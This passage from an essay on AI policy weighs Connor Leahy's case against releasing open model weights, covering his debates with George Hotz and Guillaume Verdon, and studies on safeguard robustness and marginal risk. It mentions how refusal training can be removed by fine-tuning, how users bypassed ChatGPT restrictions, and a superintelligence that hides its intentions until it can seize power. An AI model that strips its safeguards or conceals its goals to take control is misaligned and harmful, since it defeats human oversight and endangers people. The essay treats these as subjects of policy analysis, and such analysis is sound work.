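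Leahy now uses a different kind of threshold for danger. EleutherAI judged a model by comparing it with those that already existed, and Leahy was still using that standard in his 2023 comment when he wrote that the group would not push the frontier. His later warnings concern what a system can do, regardless of who else has one. The two standards agree while the leading models are harmless, but they can differ once those models are dangerous, because a slightly weaker model passes the comparison and may be dangerous too. For example, better closed models existed when Meta released Llama 3, yet Leahy thought it might be enough to build AGI.

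His estimate of how much time is left has not changed much. In 2022 he already thought that human-level AI was coming quite soon, and said that even a 30% chance of it within five years was enough to act on. In June 2023 he expected matters to reach a critical point in the next couple of years, and in November 2024 he again put the deadline in the next couple of years. The 2023 forecast has not exactly failed, because he allowed that governments might slow things down or that somebody might build a controllable system first. But his deadline has moved later as time has passed, which makes it weak support for urgent measures.

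Leahy's comment is therefore a fair answer to people who thought that EleutherAI believed in releasing everything, though it leaves out much of his thinking. He still holds that some models are too dangerous to publish, but he has given up the belief that made publishing the others seem nearly harmless.

### His verdict on EleutherAI

In 2022 Leahy said that publishing GPT-J "may have been a mistake", but that he did not think it was one. He mentioned research that EleutherAI's models had made possible, including work on editing facts stored in models and experiments at the safety organisation Redwood Research. He said that building the models had also taught him things he could not have learned from papers, and he used that knowledge to set up Conjecture. He added that four of the five core members who changed jobs because of EleutherAI went into alignment.

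Leahy and his colleagues would have learned as much by training GPT-J and keeping it, but the researchers at other laboratories needed the weights.

He was more critical of the open-source groups that had split off from EleutherAI or grown up around it, some of which did believe in releasing everything. He strongly disagreed with them and thought what they were making was a bad idea. He also conceded to the Open Source Initiative that some of EleutherAI's later effects "may not have been a good idea", and that he had been guilty of building bigger systems because it was more fun than making them safe. This shows some regret, but not a wish that he had kept the models private. When he introduced himself to the Canadian senators in 2026, he listed his time as head of an open-source research collective among his credentials.

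## How do open-source advocates answer, and do their replies hold?

Leahy has defended his position against two opponents on Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast about AI. In 2023 he debated George Hotz, a programmer known for breaking the security of the iPhone and the PlayStation 3.

### The debate with George Hotz

Hotz agreed that AI will surpass people and that this is dangerous, but he thought people could influence only who would have it. A farmer rules his chickens because he is more intelligent than they are, and Hotz expected to be in the chickens' position if only trusted organisations could run the best systems. He wanted an AI on his own computer that would act in his interest, for instance by recognising the spam and propaganda that other people used AI to direct at him.

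Leahy granted that a sadist in control of a superintelligence could be worse than extinction, but he did not expect anyone to gain that control. He argued that unless somebody solves alignment, superintelligent systems will fight or bargain with one another and ignore people, who will fare about as badly as horses did after cars replaced them.

Hotz answered that many AIs with different aims would thwart one another, as people now thwart anyone who wants too much power. This was their main disagreement, and Leahy had the stronger argument. Rivalry may keep any one system from taking everything, but the rivals could still leave nothing for humanity. Hotz's approach therefore protects people only if many of the systems are friendly, and his plan for achieving that was to treat his AI as an equal and hope for the best. Leahy said he would agree with most of what Hotz had said if he thought AIs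 were friendly by default.

Leahy also asked whether Hotz could make an open-weight Llama model that nobody could trick into misbehaving. Hotz said no, because an AI could be on his side and still be exploitable, and he believed a weaker intelligence can never hold out against a stronger one. This is hard to reconcile with his wish for a home computer that could defend him against a data centre. Hotz was willing to support a law that kept any one organisation from acquiring half of the world's computing power, or perhaps even a fifth, and he suggested forcing developers to publish their software. So by his own account, public weights are not enough to keep power in balance.

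Leahy then imagined that the two of them had discovered a much better way to build AI. Hotz said he would publish it at once, because otherwise government agents would come and take it. He doubted that one discovery could give anyone more than about a tenfold advantage, which he thought would not upset the balance of power. Leahy replied that the advantage could compound, since a thousand copies of a system as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann could find further improvements.

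Hotz conceded that publication would also arm the few people who want humanity dead. He compared this to Signal, the encrypted messaging app, which both men considered a great good even though terrorists use it. Leahy said the question was then whether a technology favours attack or defence, and asked about a weapon that anyone could make in a kitchen and that would destroy everything. Hotz thought humanity would be doomed in that case whatever it did. He said only tyranny could stop people from building the weapon, and he would rather die than live under it. Leahy thought a large coalition could agree not to build it without becoming a tyranny.

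Hotz's position is consistent, but at this point it rests on a preference that most people probably do not share. He also said in his opening statement that it was unclear whether AI favours attackers or defenders. If that is unclear, wide distribution is a gamble, and people who would accept some restrictions to survive get little reason from his argument to take it.

### The debate with Guillaume Verdon

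Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance faster. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), he warned of too much legislation and of centralised control. The debate lasted about three hours, with under ten minutes on open-source fighter jets.

*My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a critical viewer's notes, recounts how Leahy demanded to know whether the blueprints of the F-16 should be open source, and then whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be. The viewer complained that Leahy kept assuming what he had to prove, that AI was already dangerous enough to stop. A commenter defended Leahy, saying that Verdon seemed to think open source was always good and that Leahy was testing this belief. Leahy's question is a good objection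 to that belief. But someone can want to keep such an AI private and still support releasing models that can't design a jet.

According to the viewer, Verdon accepted that some technologies might deserve a ban and that institutions needed improvement, but thought it was far too early to act on AI. Leahy asked how anyone would know when the time had come, and shouted that Verdon had no plan. Leahy's question is fair, but he has not said at what level of capability publication should stop either.

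Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who sympathises with Leahy, noted in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* that Verdon kept switching between reasonable claims and much stronger ones. He also acknowledged that the two men spent far more time examining Verdon's views than Leahy's. The debate therefore exposed gaps in Verdon's case for openness but hardly tested Leahy's case against it.

### Concentrated power

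Other advocates make Hotz's main argument without mentioning Leahy. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, told the United Nations Open Source Week in 2026 that open-source AI is the only way for countries to control their own AI and preserve their cultures. He expects AI to mediate nearly everything people read and do online, which would give whoever owns the models great influence. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that in July Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, similarly presented widely available superintelligence as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments. EleutherAI had already argued in its paper on GPT-NeoX-20B that powerful organisations were more dangerous than random individuals.

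Some advocates add that the fear of AI is a pretext. Fortune (2024) reported that the investor Marc Andreessen accused another investor, Vinod Khosla, of lobbying to ban open-source AI after Khosla had praised OpenAI. Belshaw (2026), in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, took from LeCun's speech that people exaggerate the dangers, probably so that regulation will destroy open-source competitors. This accusation fits poorly with the events of 2026. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open weights. Anthropic did not sign, but according to Axios its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory safety tests rather than a blanket ban. The accusation fits Leahy even less well, because he wants to stop the large companies too. He told the Future of Life Institute that no corporation really wants regulation,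 and that AI companies ask for voluntary commitments and further study to stall, as tobacco companies did.

The worry about power is still serious. In August 2026 Scott Alexander, who considers himself neutral on the question, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user. A company can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time. If AI becomes as important as both sides expect, this could determine whether users are independent or what he calls "corporate serfs".

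Leahy's best answer is that publishing weights distributes the models but not the power. The large companies keep their chips, their customers and whatever they have not yet released, and they can run a public model on a far larger scale than anyone can at home. Many benefits of openness also do not require a frontier model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with two examples that a ban on superintelligence would not affect: a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal.

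Leahy's proposal would still leave power concentrated, but in a different way. Governments would have to inspect data centres and punish violators, and Hotz feared governments more than companies. Companies could also still keep the strongest permitted models to themselves. The proposal answers the charge that Leahy is protecting a monopoly, but it leaves open who should be able to own the AI that remains legal.

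### Research and safeguards

Stella Biderman, who became EleutherAI's executive director, updated the group's founding argument in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum. She argued that outsiders cannot answer basic questions about a closed model, such as whether it is inventing something or repeating its training data, and that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test their models' limits. She thought safety filters were much better at making models look safe than at making them safe. This agrees with Leahy's observation that users got past ChatGPT's restrictions within hours, though he concluded that nobody should publish such systems and she concluded that more people should study them.

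Leahy's side could reply that developers can give selected researchers access without publishing the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. But companies can evidently withdraw access they grant voluntarily, though a law could prevent this. Biderman gave the example of Baldur, a model for formal mathematical reasoning that several academics helped Google create. They lost access to it when the project ended. Google had also not released Minerva, the mathematical model that Baldur was built on. When EleutherAI published its own models for mathematics, academics at more than a dozen universities got in touch about using them.

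Biderman's argument requires more than weights, though, because someone who wants to know whether a model has memorised a text needs the training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Researchers can still look inside these models and retrain them, but the releases provide only part of the openness that she defended.

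A study from her own organisation shows what full control over training makes possible, and it bears directly on Leahy's claim that people will strip the safeguards from any published model. Developers usually train a model on nearly everything and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights can undo the refusal training, often with a few dozen steps of further training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering text related to biological weapons from the training data. They first used a list of telltale terms, then a program that checked the documents the list had caught. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

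The filtered models did badly on questions about biological threats but matched the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. To simulate an attack, the team then trained the filtered models on the material that had been filtered out. The models resisted this training well for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

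This is good evidence that a published model can keep some protection after its developer loses control of it. But the protection fails if somebody supplies the missing information, for example by connecting the model to a search tool. The paper recommends filtering only as one of several layers of defence. The tests measured knowledge related to weapons, not the ability to make one, and the models were small by the standards of 2025. A larger model might work out some of what the filter removed.

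The method will probably transfer badly to hacking, because a model that can repair software also knows much of what it needs to attack it. It also doesn't address Leahy's greatest fear, a system that pursues its own goals, because that danger doesn't come from any particular set of documents. The team trained its own models, so the study is a better argument for funding open research than for publishing the strongest models.

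### Marginal risk

EleutherAI argued in 2021 that a language model added little to what troll farms could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a general method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The analyst names a specific threat, then estimates the risk without open models and how well existing defences cope with it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Most of the misuse studies that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed left out some of these steps. For instance, a test showing that a model will explain how to obtain a dangerous virus proves little unless it also shows what a person could learn from a search engine.

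The method is a sound correction to alarming demonstrations, but its result depends on what the open model is compared with. An open model can add risk even when a closed model has the same dangerous ability, because the closed model's developer can refuse requests and ban customers. The open model should therefore be compared with what a malicious person could actually get out of the closed model.

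Small additions also accumulate. Suppose each new open model makes an attack 5% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. After twenty releases, the attack is about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Someone who assesses each release only against the last will approve them all, because no single increase looks alarming. Also comparing each model with a fixed starting point can fix this, though it makes it harder to say which developer is responsible.

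Leahy's deeper objection is that the method requires waiting for evidence, which may not appear before a catastrophe. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten gives the best argument for waiting anyway. He expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective. The attacks he looked at, all by non-state groups, killed a median of zero people, so the early effect might be an anthrax campaign that kills two people instead of one. He expects the government to panic at that point and ban everything. He admits that attacks are so rare, and progress so fast, that nobody may attempt one between those two stages, but he thinks widespread hacking would raise the alarm anyway.

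A ban would stop the next model, but it could not recall the one that had just helped to kill someone, or any stronger model already public. Alexander does not discuss this difficulty. Waiting for a warning is safe only if the models public by then cannot do something much worse. He also excludes the danger that concerns Leahy most, a superintelligence that means to seize power. He expects it to hide its intentions until it is ready, so nobody should wait for it to give a warning.

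He worries less about an open model seizing power because closed models will be months ahead of it and, if they are aligned, could help people prepare. He also thinks that people who download a model can use it but cannot improve on it, because that takes enormous computing power. Leahy disputes this, and told the Future of Life Institute that with the right methods a single consumer graphics card might be enough for human-level AI. His only evidence was that no known law rules it out, which is a weak basis for policy.

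### If one developer withholds, will another release?

EleutherAI claimed in 2021 that withholding GPT-3 was futile because others would copy it. The claim is stronger now, because in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Axios described as performing at the frontier.

Mozilla measured the gap by the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a person. The best closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models could. Since the closed models' limit had been doubling every 5.5 months, that ratio amounts to about 4.4 months of progress. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap at about four months, and Alexander estimates six. In Mozilla's data, the open models' limit was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the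 open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Mozilla notes that the gap reopens with each round of releases.

An average can also hide large differences between tasks. On a test of expert professional work, Anthropic's Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, meaning graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. On a test in which models operate a computer by typing commands, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and the closed model Sol scored 88.8. The second result, which shows almost no gap, matters more for anyone worried about hacking.

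The short lag between closed and open models weakens the case for one developer withholding its model alone. If a company keeps its best model private now, a similar one will be free to download in about four months. That may be enough time to fix the most important software, but not to solve alignment. The company also gives up any benefits of release, and its users may switch to a Chinese model.

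Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter handles only part of the market. Astral Codex Ten notes that China's lead in open-weight models makes open release look foreign, even unpatriotic, to Americans. Parts of the Trump administration lean against open weights out of suspicion of China, but they have not explicitly asked for a full ban.

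Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. According to Axios, Huang argued in July that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. More American open models might reduce the use of Chinese ones, but they would also increase the number of capable models anyone can download. Amodei would instead tighten controls on chips and on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). By September, Washington had debated a ban on open weights and declined to impose one.

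The same short lag strengthens the case for limits that bind everyone. If whatever the leading company builds becomes openly available within months, keeping its weights private offers little lasting protection, and the only reliable way to keep a dangerous model from spreading is for nobody to build it. Leahy gave this answer when the Future of Life Institute asked him about the companies' argument that if they do not build AGI, somebody less careful will. He accepted that racing might be rational for each company individually, and that a company that dropped out would only leave the race to those who cared less. He said that in Amodei's place he would go to the president, admit that he could not stop by himself, and ask for help in stopping everyone.

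The lag also depends partly on what the leading developers do. To the extent that open models learn by distillation from closed ones, they would improve more slowly if the closed models stopped improving. "Others will release it anyway" is therefore a good prediction while the race continues, but a less reliable one if the leaders stop. How much less reliable depends on how far Chinese developers rely on American models and whether China would accept the same limits. A ban that bound only American companies would leave Moonshot, a Chinese developer, free to publish the next Kimi model.
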